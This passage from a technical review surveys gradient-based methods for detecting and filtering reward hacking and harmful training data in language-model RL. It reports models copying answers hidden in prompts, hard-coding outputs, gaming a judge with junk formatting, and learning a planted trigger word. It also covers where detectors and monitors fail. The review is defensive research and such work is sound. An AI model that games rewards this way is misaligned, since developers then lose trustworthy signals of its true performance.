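An example with two parameters shows the consequence. In this example, moving the parameters in the direction (−1, 2) makes hacks more likely, and moving them in the direction (2, −1) makes honest solutions more likely. Each change also makes the other kind of response somewhat less likely. The model attempts one task eight times. Four attempts pass and get an advantage of +1, and four fail and get −1. The direction for failures is set so that the eight directions sum to zero, because raising the probability of some responses must lower that of others. The table gives the IIF score of each rollout.

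| Passing rollouts | Each hack | Each honest success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hack, 3 honest | −1.75 | 2.75 | 1.63 |
| 2 hacks, 2 honest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 hacks, 1 honest | 2.75 | −1.75 | 1.63 |

The score doesn't depend on which of the passing rollouts solved the task. While hacks are rare, the filter may happen to remove them as outliers, but once they outnumber honest successes, it keeps the hacks and removes the honest successes. If the gradient directions of the two groups were at right angles, no passing rollout would get a negative score and the filter would keep them all.

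Hacks might dominate a real buffer sooner than their number suggests, because one hack can work on many tasks while the honest solutions differ. Consistent with this, *A Snapshot of Influence* reports that in rounds where standard PPO failed to improve the policy, the scores could become unreliable, and removing the lowest-scoring records then sometimes made the result worse. IIF amplifies whatever behavior the reward reinforces, so it needs a reward that mostly reinforces the right behavior.

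Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit. They consider training in which an automatic verifier accepts every correct response and also some incorrect ones, called hacks. Two worlds can have the same verifier even if every accepted response is correct in one and some are hacks in the other. The prompts, responses, rewards, parameters and gradients have the same distribution in both worlds, because correctness affects training only through the verifier. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot distinguish the two worlds. A method that relies on the record alone also cannot guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses, because a rule that reduces hacks in one world can reduce correct responses instead in a world where the two are swapped.

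This worst-case result allows any accepted response to be the wrong one, whereas a person who reads a rollout that edits the tests knows at once that it is a hack. But that judgement comes from outside the training record, so a reference built only from the reward doesn't contain it.

### What a trusted reference adds

*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes the reference from a small validation set with trusted rewards. It scores whole problems instead of single rollouts, so it doesn't need to recompute the advantages within a group. In the standard set-up, the current model attempts up to 200 validation problems and 5,120 candidate training problems, 16 times each. The reference is the average GRPO gradient on the validation problems. GradAlign ranks the candidates by the cosine between their gradients and this reference, and the model trains on the top quarter for ten update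 steps. The process then repeats with fresh attempts, so this is also an online filter.

The test closest to filtering bad rewards used Qwen3 8B and a set of maths problems. For half the problems, Yang and colleagues replaced the reward with a coin flip. They compared GradAlign with random selection, a rule that prefers problems the model solves about half the time, and LearnAlign, which compares the gradients of training problems with one another and uses no trusted set. All figures are percentages.

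| Selection method | Accuracy on new problems | Corrupted share of selection, start | Corrupted share, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 44.4 | 17.8 | 29.9 |
| LearnAlign | 39.1 | 33.5 | 47.5 |
| Random | 37.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Solved about half the time | 15.2 | 81.8 | 87.1 |

After 100 steps, LearnAlign was hardly better than chance at avoiding corrupted problems. GradAlign still avoided them, though less well than at the start. The rule based on difficulty did worst because rewards assigned by coin flip make any problem look as if the model solves it half the time.

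GradAlign's lead over random selection depended on the training data. When the problems came from a large collection of web data, GradAlign averaged 47.1 percent accuracy on new problems, against 45.0 percent for random selection. The lead was much larger on a mixed dataset where only 12 percent of the problems matched the target task, a number puzzle. There GradAlign reached 34.0 percent, LearnAlign 28.2 percent and random selection 10.4 percent. With a validation set of just ten puzzles, GradAlign still reached 32.7 percent.

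Coin-flip rewards are much easier to filter out than hacks. They are unrelated to what the model wrote, so their gradients have no consistent direction over many attempts, whereas a hack that works every time produces a strong and consistent gradient. Yang and colleagues showed that a trusted reference helps against noise, but they did not test it against hacking.

It should help if the hack gets a low trusted reward and the model tries the hack on the trusted problems. If a reliable check gives a reward of 0 to the hacks in the earlier group with three hacks and one honest success, a reference built from the corrected rewards points toward the honest solution. With the rollouts' original advantages, each hack then scores −1.51, the honest success 1.89 and each failure −0.66. The failures score below zero because making them less likely mostly makes hacks more likely in this group.

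If the trusted problems offer no opportunity to hack, the model's attempts at them contain no hacks to penalize. The reference gradient then points toward solving problems honestly, and a hack gets a low score only if its gradient happens to oppose that direction. A developer would want trusted problems with the same loopholes as the training problems and a hidden check that the model can't game.

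The trusted set is also only as reliable as its scoring. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) uses a similar cosine to decide which new software tasks are useful for training, with held-out tasks as the reference. An attempt at a held-out task counts as a success if it passes all the tests, so a flaw in the tests would carry over into the reference.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence on hacking from a related method. It trains a model briefly on clean data to find the main directions in which the weights move, then keeps only the part of each later update that lies along them. The model took longer to learn the hack than in ordinary training, and its true performance held up better. The method changes the updates instead of dropping rollouts, but its trusted directions also come from outside the flawed reward.

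### The price of trust

GradAlign uses about 65 percent more compute than unfiltered training. Nearly all of the extra compute goes to generating attempts and computing gradients on candidate problems, most of which go unused. IIF also computes gradients for its scores, but it adds much less compute because it scores only the rollouts already in the buffer.

The scores are also noisy. Yang and colleagues computed the cosines twice, with separate samples of the model's answers. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 answers per problem, 0.49 with 128, and 0.79 with 512. Most of their experiments used only 16 answers per problem. That can be enough to improve a training set on average, but it gives little reason to trust the decision on any one problem. The validation set must also resemble the target task, or the filter will favour the wrong problems.

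For reward hacking, most of the effort goes into finding out which responses are correct. Moya and colleagues measured how much this information helps, using a small model that replaces digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

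They then used the true rule to audit accepted answers during training, and corrected each update with a gradient that made the audited hacks less likely. They removed any part of this gradient that would change the overall acceptance rate, so that suppressing hacks would favour correct answers instead of rejected ones. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2 percent of the test answers were correct, compared with 95.2 percent when they audited a random quarter. Checking a quarter of the answers is easy when a program can apply the true rule, but for code or long written answers it could mean thousands of careful reviews in every round.

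## Recognising reward hacking from gradient patterns

If hacks and honest solutions had visibly different gradients, reviewers could label a few responses of each kind and use the gradients to sort the rest. Gradient Fingerprint (GRIFT), a method by Wang and colleagues, works this way and needs only 32 labels per checkpoint. It targets hacks that aren't mentioned in the model's written output, such as copying an answer hidden in the prompt while writing out a plausible solution.

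### From a response to a fingerprint

GRIFT scores responses offline, at one saved checkpoint, in six steps:

1. Compare each layer's activations on the responses with those of the layer before, and choose the five layers where they change most.
2. Add LoRA parameters to the attention matrices of those layers, and compute each response's gradient for these parameters only.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers by random projection and scale it to length 1. The result is the response's fingerprint.
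4. Split the fingerprints into two clusters with K-means, an algorithm that puts each one in the cluster with the nearer centre (the average of the cluster).
5. Have a judge label the 16 responses nearest each centre. The cluster with the larger share of honest responses becomes the honest cluster, and the other becomes the hacking cluster.
6. Score every response by its distances from the two centres.

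In the experiments, GPT-5.3 stood in for a human expert as the judge. Its instructions didn't say what the loophole was.

GRIFT uses the gradient of the plain language-model loss, without the advantage, so a hack has the same fingerprint whether reinforcement learning would encourage or discourage it. This caused no problem in Wang and colleagues' filtering experiment, because the model was then trained to imitate every response the filter kept. A developer using GRIFT inside GRPO would also have to check the sign of each advantage.

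### What the score measures

Let f be a fingerprint, μ_hack and μ_honest the two centres, and d_hack and d_honest the squared distances from f to each of them. The score is

S = exp(−d_hack) / (exp(−d_hack) + exp(−d_honest)).

A response near the hacking centre has a small d_hack and therefore a high score. The paper's introduction mistakenly reverses this, giving honest responses higher scores, but a high score means hacking in both the formula and the explanation next to it. A filter based on the introduction would keep the hacks and remove the honest responses.

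Distance and cosine are closely related here. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

A cosine of 1 gives a squared distance of 0, a cosine of 0 gives 2, and a cosine of −1 gives 4, so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by cosine. The centres are averages and usually shorter than 1, so their lengths matter too. Expanding both distances gives

S = σ(2f · (μ_hack − μ_honest) + ‖μ_honest‖² − ‖μ_hack‖²),

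where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The two squared lengths are the same for every response. GRIFT therefore ranks responses by the inner product of their fingerprints with a single reference direction, hacking minus honest. He and colleagues' harmful-minus-safe score has the same form, but they chose the answers for their reference in advance, whereas GRIFT gets its reference from clusters in the model's own responses.

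The score isn't a calibrated probability. If the hacking centre is at (0, 0.8) and the honest centre is at (0.8, 0), the fingerprint (0.6, 0.8) has a squared distance of 0.36 from the hacking centre and 0.68 from the honest one, which gives a score of 0.58. The highest possible score is 0.98, which occurs when the fingerprint equals the hacking centre and points in the opposite direction from an honest centre of length 1.

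### Detecting hacks in three tasks

Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on maths problems (BigMath), programming tasks (APPS) and multiple-choice logic questions (AR-LSAT). They disguised the correct answer as a problem ID in the BigMath prompts and planted a similar hint in APPS. AR-LSAT needs no hint because a model can earn the reward by guessing.

The maths and code responses were labelled by replacing the hint with a wrong one. A response counted as honest if the model still solved the problem, and as a hack if it succeeded only with the correct hint. For AR-LSAT, GPT-5 judged the reasoning, and a right answer with faulty reasoning counted as a hack, although it might be better described as a lucky guess.

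GRIFT was compared with two other detectors. One was a chain-of-thought monitor, a language model that reads the response and judges whether it is a hack. The other, TRACE, cuts off the model's reasoning at various points, makes it answer from what is left, and measures how often those answers earn the reward. A model that copies a hint can often answer correctly after very little reasoning.

The results are F1 scores, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall (the share of bad examples that the detector finds).

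| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, steps 5 to 15 | 0.67 to 0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |
| APPS | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |
| AR-LSAT | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.4 |

GRIFT's lead is large, but the comparison with the monitor isn't quite even. The monitor was a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters (32 billion for code), while the much stronger GPT-5.3 labelled GRIFT's clusters. F1 also depends on how common hacks are. They made up 78 percent of AR-LSAT responses by step 30. At that rate, a detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of 0.88 for finding hacks. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing detectors than for predicting how well a filter would work.

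At step 10 on BigMath, 82 percent of the responses in the honest cluster were honest by the wrong-hint test, as were 34 percent of those in the hacking cluster. Removing the whole hacking cluster would have discarded about one honest response for every two hacks. On code, only 55 to 59 percent of the honest cluster was honest, compared with about 9 percent of the hacking cluster. GPT-5.3 rated at least 94 percent of its sample from the honest code cluster as honest, so it missed many hacks. It still rated the honest cluster above the hacking cluster at every checkpoint, which is enough for GRIFT to work.

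The wrong-hint test may also partly measure problem difficulty. A model is more likely to need the hint on a hard problem, so the hacks will tend to be answers to harder problems. The clusters could therefore reflect difficulty as well as hacking. Comparing hacks and honest solutions on equally hard problems would help separate the two.

### Could a simpler signal do the same?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether activations or text embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) could replace gradients. The activations came from the same five layers as the gradients. The table gives F1 scores on BigMath.

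| Step | GRIFT | Activations, clustered | Text embeddings, clustered | Activations, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Gradients outperformed clustered activations by 6 to 12 points up to step 15. After that, more than 90 percent of responses were hacks, and all three clustering methods failed.

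The classifier's low scores are hard to explain. A linear classifier can learn any flat boundary, including the one k-means draws between two clusters, so with labels it should do at least about as well as k-means on the same activations. It may have had too few examples or been trained badly, so its result is weak evidence that activations lack the information.

On AR-LSAT, using five carefully chosen layers instead of all of them raised GRIFT's F1 by 4 to 10 points and made it 3.6 times faster.

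Response length doesn't explain the results, since hacks and honest responses were about equally long. But Wang and colleagues did not test another simple signal, the probability that the model gave to each response. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used GRPO to reinforce a planted habit in a small Qwen model, which learned to write the nonsense word "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained "frobnitz". After 100 steps, most responses to such prompts contained the word, so a response without it was unusual for the model. The average log-probability of a response's tokens then identified the habit with an AUC of 0.72 in one run, about the same as the gradient's norm (0.72) and better than its direction (0.67). GRIFT might similarly be detecting how typical a response is for the model, although this should matter less before hacking becomes common.

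### Filtering once, before hacks dominate

For the filtering experiment, Wang and colleagues trained each model with reinforcement learning and stopped before hacking dominated, at step 10 for BigMath and step 20 for code. They sampled responses to the training prompts from this checkpoint and kept those with correct final answers. They then used GRIFT to remove suspected hacks and fine-tuned the checkpoint on the remaining responses. The filter ran only once, and no reinforcement learning followed, so the model could not adapt to the filter or develop new hacks.

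The table gives accuracy in percent. For BigMath and code, the "true" columns count only problems that the model also solves with a wrong hint.

| Training | BigMath, true | Code, true | Code, correct hint | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no hints | 48.4 | 36.5 | | |
| Reinforcement learning continued, no filter | 5.7 | 16.2 | 81.9 | 44.3 |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 49.5 | 45.6 |
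| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 54.6 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned after TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 67.2 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuned after GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 | 32.8 | 53.5 |

Most of the filter's apparent gain on BigMath, from 5.7 to 37.1 percent, comes from stopping early. The checkpoint already scored 30.5 percent, which accounts for about four fifths of the gain. Random selection is the fairer comparison, and GRIFT beat it by 5.1 points on BigMath, 7.4 on code and 5.2 on AR-LSAT.

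These differences amount to 22 of 440 maths problems, 20 of 271 programming tasks and 12 of 230 logic questions. Each method has one reported result, so chance could explain some of the differences, but GRIFT came first on all three tasks. Its lead over TRACE was only 9 problems on BigMath and 7 on AR-LSAT.

On the code task, weak filtering can be worse than no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a random selection, or on the responses that TRACE kept, lowered true accuracy below the checkpoint's and made the model rely more on the hint. GRIFT raised true accuracy and sharply reduced this reliance. On BigMath, 88 percent of the responses GRIFT kept passed the wrong-hint test, compared with 71 percent for TRACE. The resulting model was still 11.3 points less accurate than one trained on clean data.

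### Gradient length as a warning sign

GRIFT scales every gradient to length 1, which discards its size, but size may still reveal when a training run starts to go wrong. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school maths problems with another small model as the judge. The trained model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. Its rewards rose while its true accuracy collapsed, and the norm (length) of the overall gradient began to rise at about the same time.

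They argue that such hacks exploit sharp peaks in the reward. If adding brackets turns a bad score into a good one, two nearly identical answers get very different rewards. An answer's true quality should change little with its formatting, so at least one of those rewards must be wrong. Near a sharp peak, small changes to the parameters change the reward a lot, which tends to make gradients large. The formal proof assumes continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, so for language models the evidence is experimental. Penalising the gradient norm raised the model's final accuracy from 20.7 to 41.0 percent.

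The penalty did much less against a planted hint. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* tested it on the same BigMath loophole used to evaluate GRIFT. After one pass through the data, the average true reward was 0.39 with the penalty and 0.19 without it, but after two passes both had fallen to zero. Copying a hint may not be a sharp peak, because it works however the model phrases the answer. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the reward could have flat but wrong peaks, in which case the norm would mislead developers.

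The direction in which the weights move during training may be a better sign of this loophole. The same BigMath experiments compared the main direction of movement by step 20 with that by step 80. Their cosine similarity averaged about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a run that learned to hack.

The gradient norm can rise over a training run even if individual hacks don't have large gradients. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the gradient norms that Wang and colleagues measured for single responses.

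| Task and step | Hacks | Honest responses |
|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT, step 5 | 0.33 ± 0.45 | 0.25 ± 0.13 |
| AR-LSAT, step 10 | 0.36 ± 0.42 | 0.31 ± 0.12 |
| BigMath, step 5 | 0.23 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.12 |
| BigMath, step 10 | 0.27 ± 0.09 | 0.22 ± 0.09 |

The ranges overlap heavily. The clearest difference is on BigMath at step 10, where the norm would give an AUC of about 0.65 if both groups were normally distributed.

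The overall norm also depends on how closely the gradients in a batch align. If 256 gradients of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 0.06, compared with 1 if they all point the same way. A hack that spreads across many tasks could therefore raise the overall norm a great deal without making any single gradient longer.

In GRPO, the gradient norm also rises when more groups have mixed rewards, since only those groups contribute to the update. Nautiyal's bonus for the nonsense word created such groups. Of the rollouts selected by ranking training steps by norm alone, 39 to 42 percent had earned the bonus, compared with about 9 percent expected by chance. In two of his three runs, this ranking matched or beat every method designed to detect the behaviour itself. But it only identified which steps had trained the model, and within those steps no method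 did much better than chance.

Nautiyal then scored individual responses at one checkpoint per run, after adjusting for the probability the model assigned to each. The table gives the AUC.

| Run | Gradient direction | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The runs differed only in their random seeds. In the second run, a fresh sample of responses from the same checkpoint lowered the AUC for direction from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance. Nautiyal's habit depends on one word in a long response, so its signal may be weaker than that of a hack that shapes the whole answer. Even so, a single run is not enough to show that direction works and norm doesn't, or the reverse.

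The signal was more stable in the gradient of the nonsense word alone. This gradient had a positive cosine similarity, between 0.11 and 0.30 in all three runs, with a reference built from the word's use in real responses. When the reference instead put the word at the start of an artificial reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative. A hack filter might therefore work better if it scored the suspicious part of a response and used references from the same kind of context.

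### Predicting hacks without gradients

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts before training which prompts are likely to spread hacking, without computing gradient similarity. Its simulator tracks the probability that a model will solve, hack or otherwise fail each programming task. It learns from past training runs how an outcome on one prompt changes these probabilities on others.

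The simulator gives each prompt two learned vectors, u for the effect it has on other prompts and v for how it responds to them. In simplified form, a rollout on prompt j with advantage A changes the tendency to hack on prompt i by an amount proportional to

A · (uⱼ · vᵢ).

This resembles the similarity score for rollouts, which is the advantage times an inner product of gradients. But the vectors here come from observed behaviour, so they can capture effects that build up over many updates.

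Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacks would first make up half the rollouts of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups. The typical error was 11.3 percent, and the predicted order of the set-ups had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real one. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67. A model that hacked more at the start could take longer to reach half, so the initial hacking rate was not a reliable predictor.

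They then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training prompts. In real runs with these orderings, hacking became dominant 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orderings. The simulator also ranks prompts by how strongly hacking on each one spreads to other prompts. The highest-ranked prompt was one where the model hard-coded answers to particular inputs. Removing high-ranked prompts would be a form of filtering, but the real runs tested only reordering.

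### Filtering at every step

No published experiment appears to have tested a gradient-similarity filter against reward hacking at every step of a reinforcement learning run. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* comes closest, with an online filter that drops rollouts that oppose a reference built from human-preferred answers. The paper tested this filter on ordinary reasoning problems without a planted loophole.

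That filter seems to respond to how the model reached an answer. For Llama 3 8B on maths problems, GPT-4o checked rollouts with correct final answers for flaws. It found skipped steps in 27 percent of the rollouts that the filter removed and 11 percent of those it kept. Faulty logic that happened to give the right answer was rarer, at 2.1 and 0.8 percent. GPT-4o found no flaw in about 70 percent of the correct rollouts that the filter removed, and a skipped step is often harmless, so these results give little indication of how well the filter would catch deliberate cheating.

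Other methods counter hacking at every step without scoring rollouts by gradient similarity. One projects the whole update onto trusted directions. Another, from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), trains two sets of LoRA parameters and keeps only one at the end. A separate monitor flags suspected hacks in each batch, and the flagged rollouts contribute nothing to the gradient for the set that developers keep.

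## Setting the threshold and counting false positives

A similarity score only ranks examples, so someone still has to choose a threshold for removing them. When bad examples are rare, almost any threshold removes many more good examples than bad ones.

### Rare bad examples in a large dataset

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 100 are bad. The score has an AUC of 0.865, the figure that Reddy and colleagues measured for insecure code on Mistral. Turning an AUC into counts requires an assumption about how the scores are spread. Let good and bad examples follow bell curves of the same width, with the bad curve shifted upward by d standard deviations. Then

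AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.865 gives d = 1.56.

A threshold with a false positive rate of 5 percent lies 1.645 standard deviations above the average good score, which is just above the average bad score. It therefore catches slightly less than half of the bad examples:

- Bad examples caught: 100 × Φ(1.56 − 1.645) ≈ 47
- Good examples removed: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
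- Precision: 47 / (47 + 495) ≈ 9 percent

For Qwen the AUC was 0.604, which gives d = 0.37. At the same false positive rate, the filter catches 100 × Φ(0.37 − 1.645) ≈ 10 bad examples. Its precision is 10 / (10 + 495), or about 2 percent, compared with 1 percent for removing examples at random.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other.

| False positive rate | Good examples removed | Bad caught (AUC 0.865) | Precision | Bad caught (AUC 0.604) | Precision |
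|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 15 | 24% | 1 | 3% |
| 5% | 495 | 47 | 9% | 10 | 2% |
| 20% | 1,980 | 76 | 4% | 32 | 2% |
| 53% | 5,285 | 95 | 2% | 68 | 1% |

In general, if r is the share of bad examples in the data, c the share of them that the filter catches, and f the false positive rate, then

precision = r·c / (r·c + (1 − r)·f).

Even if the filter caught every bad example (c = 1), a false positive rate of 5 percent would limit precision to 17 percent here. Catching half of the bad examples with 50 percent precision would require a false positive rate of about 0.5 percent, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97 for these bell curves.

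The problem of false positives is hard to see on a balanced test set. Reddy and colleagues compared 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 secure ones, and the 5 percent threshold has a precision of 90 percent on data split evenly like this.

The assumption of bell curves matters too, because very different filters can have the same AUC. Suppose 73 of the 100 bad examples score above every good one and the other 27 score like good ones. The AUC is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.865, and a high threshold catches 73 bad examples without removing any good ones. Suppose instead that 27 percent of the good examples score like bad ones and the rest score lower. The AUC is again 0.865, but a threshold with a 5 percent false positive rate catches only about 19 bad examples, with a precision below 4 percent.

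For openly unsafe examples, the first case may be closer to the truth. In the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, less than 1 percent of the data was unsafe, but cosine similarity on Llama 3.1 8B had an average precision of about 0.44 after they added refusals. Insecure code is probably harder to filter. The AUCs of 0.865 and 0.604 come from models that had already become misaligned. On Qwen coding models not yet trained on the insecure code, Reddy and colleagues found AUCs between 0.507 and 0.590, and on the original Mistral the AUC was 0.431, worse than guessing. The precision of a filter run before training would therefore be closer to the 2 percent than to the 9 percent.

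### Removing a fixed share

The simplest rule is to remove a fixed share of the data, but to choose that share well, the developer must know roughly how much of the data is harmful. Every removal from a clean dataset is a false positive, while a 20 percent cut to a dataset that is half harmful leaves most of the harmful examples in. If 1 percent of Tulu 3 were harmful, the precision of SafeTulu's 20 percent cut could not exceed 5 percent.

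Reddy and colleagues tested other shares on Llama 3.2 1B, again filtering before training and averaging three runs per setting. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Share removed | Gradient score | Text judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 35.0 | 36.3 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 35.0 |
| 20% | 30.3 | 39.0 |
| 40% | 39.0 | 43.0 |

Removing 20 percent of the training examples by gradient score helped, but removing 40 percent lost the whole benefit. Reddy and colleagues suggest that, past a certain point, a filter starts removing ordinary-looking examples that support safety. This is plausible, but they did not remove 40 percent at random for comparison, so some of the loss could come from having less data.

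The best share might also differ for another model or dataset. Finding it took several training runs per setting and a safety test to compare them, so this rule takes more work than it appears to.

### Removing a share of the negative scores

For some references, zero seems a natural threshold. IIF, the online filter for reinforcement learning, scores each record by whether it helps or hurts the expected return, so a threshold of zero would drop every record scored as harmful. *A Snapshot of Influence* tested dropping different shares of the records with negative scores, starting with the most negative. The table shows the percentage reduction in training rounds the filtered runs needed compared with standard training, averaged over a range of performance levels. LunarLander simulates a spacecraft landing, and Acrobot is a two-part pendulum that the program has to swing upward.

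| Negative records dropped | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5 | 29.2 | 67.5 | 28.2 |
| 25% | 30.5 | 35.1 | 60.3 | 22.7 |
| 50% | 33.7 | 36.7 | 67.0 | 10.2 |
| 100% | 32.7 | 35.0 | 75.4 | 8.9 |

On LunarLander, dropping all the negative records gave only a third of the benefit of dropping an eighth of them. On FrozenLake and Acrobot, the fraction dropped made little difference above 25 percent. *A Snapshot of Influence* concludes that harder tasks need less filtering, though its MiniGrid results are mixed. Dropping all the negative records was best there by this measure, but dropping an eighth was best for reaching the peak performance of standard training.

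The paper attributes the harm from heavy filtering to the fact that the effect of removing many records can differ from the sum of their individual scores. Suppose a parameter starts at 0 and its best value is 1. One group of records pushes it up by 2 in total, and another pushes it down by 1. The second group gets negative scores at the start because the parameter needs to increase. Training on all the records moves the parameter to 1, but removing the second group moves it to 2, which is as far from the best value as it was at the start.

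For its main results, *A Snapshot of Influence* used the share that had worked best on each task: 50 percent on three tasks, 12.5 percent on two and 6.25 percent on one. A developer with a new task wouldn't know the best share in advance, so the reported gains are somewhat optimistic. Still, almost every share tested gave better results than standard training.

### Fitting curves and searching

GradShield sets its threshold from the distribution of scores. Hu and colleagues fit the scores with a single bell curve and with a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, they treat the lower-scoring group as safe and set the threshold at that group's highest score. Otherwise, they set it two standard deviations above the average score.

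The second rule would still remove about 228 of every 10,000 examples from clean, bell-shaped data. GradShield avoids this loss in most cases because it filters only after a fine-tuned model has failed a safety test.

If the model trained on the filtered data is still unsafe, the algorithm fits the curves to the remaining examples and lowers the threshold. If the model is safe but does its task too badly, the algorithm raises the threshold. This is a binary search, since each attempt narrows the range of possible thresholds. After a set number of failures, the provider rejects the job. (The printed algorithm contains what is probably a slip. Once it has raised the threshold, it also drops the lowest-scoring examples, which should be the safest.)

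Hu and colleagues tested the search by varying the harmful share of a 1,000-example dataset. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Harmful share | No filter | One search | Two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 1 | |
| 30% | 98 | 2 | |
| 50% | 98 | 26 | 1 |
| 70% | 99 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 97 | 95 | 25 |

With 90 percent harmful data, one search achieved almost nothing, and even after two searches the model complied with a quarter of the harmful requests. The rule based on a single curve shows how this can happen. Suppose harmless scores are centred on 0 and harmful ones on 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. If 10 percent of the data is harmful, the threshold is 3.5 and catches 68 percent of the harmful examples. If 90 percent is harmful, the harmful scores pull up the average, so the threshold rises to 6.7 and catches only 0.3 percent. The mixture is meant to prevent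 this, but evidently it wasn't enough in the hardest case.

The search also stops at the first threshold that passes both tests, so it limits false positives only as far as the task test can detect them. The task test in this experiment, which scored the overlap between the model's summaries and reference summaries from 0 to 1, was not very sensitive. The model scored 0.34 before fine-tuning, about 0.53 after training on data with 900 harmless examples, and 0.51 with only 100. The filter could probably have removed most of the 900 without a noticeable drop in the score.

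### Calibrating on known harmful examples

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold to catch a chosen share of harmful examples. The method adds a fixed module after the last layer of an open model before its release. When someone later fine-tunes the model, the module checks each example and blocks the gradient of any that looks harmful, so the earlier layers don't learn from it. The check runs online, with the current model, but the threshold stays as it was at release. The method assumes that users can't easily remove the module.

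The score comes from activations instead of gradient similarity:

r = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖.

Here h is the model's internal representation of the example, and the matrix W keeps only the directions in which known harmful examples have small components. Harmful examples therefore tend to have a low r. The developers compute r for n known harmful examples and sort the values from lowest to highest. To block a fraction b of these examples, they set the threshold to the value at position b·n, rounded up. With 200 examples and b = 0.95, the threshold is the 190th value.

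The same rule works for a gradient-similarity score, with the order reversed because harmful examples score high.

In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues set b to 1, so the threshold was the highest value among the known harmful examples. For two of the three sources of harmful data, the module still let through every safe example. For the third, BeaverTails, the false positive rate was 21 percent on Qwen3 14B and 31 percent on Llama 3.1 8B.

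The attack success rate did not rise after harmful fine-tuning, but the calibration set included the harmful training examples, so a threshold at the highest value was bound to block them. If the threshold were instead set at the most extreme of 100 held-out harmful examples, we would expect about 1 in 101 new ones from the same source to fall beyond it. This estimate does not apply to examples from a different source.

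This rule fixes the share of harmful examples caught and lets the false positive rate vary. In the opening example, catching 95 percent of the harmful examples meant removing 53 percent of the good ones, even with an AUC of 0.865. With b = 1, a single unusual harmful example can determine the threshold.

The scores also shift during training. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on harmless data, the threshold needed to block 95 percent of harmful examples changed noticeably at first and then settled. When they adjusted the threshold at each check, more than 75 percent of safe examples still passed in the hardest case. A released module can't make that adjustment, so its error rates could be worse.

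A developer who cares more about false positives could calibrate on known good examples instead. Setting the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of those examples' scores gives a false positive rate of about 0.5 percent on similar data. This requires at least several hundred good examples, which must be as hard to tell from bad ones as the good examples in the real training data are. Huang and colleagues report that Alpaca's ordinary instructions and the safe examples in BeaverTails lead to different thresholds, because the BeaverTails examples are harder to tell from harmful data.

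### Splitting the data into two clusters

GRIFT uses K-means to sort responses into its two clusters without a threshold. But K-means favours clusters of similar size, even when the real groups are very unequal, because it searches for the split with the smallest total squared distance from each point to its cluster's centre.

In this example, 100 responses lie on a line. Half of the hacks are at 0 and half are at 2, perhaps because the hack comes in two versions, and the honest responses are at 5. The table gives the total squared distance for two ways of splitting the responses.

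| Responses | Hacks apart from honest | Hacks at 0 apart from everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hacks, 50 honest | 50 | 150 |
| 90 hacks, 10 honest | 90 | 74 |

K-means separates hacks from honest responses correctly when there are equal numbers of each. With 90 hacks and 10 honest responses, it puts 45 hacks in one cluster and the other 45 in a cluster with all the honest responses. A filter that keeps the cluster with more honest responses then keeps 45 hacks along with the 10 honest responses.

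Wang and colleagues give this explanation for GRIFT's collapse on BigMath once more than 90 percent of responses were hacks. They consider the failure less important in practice because a developer would want to act earlier.

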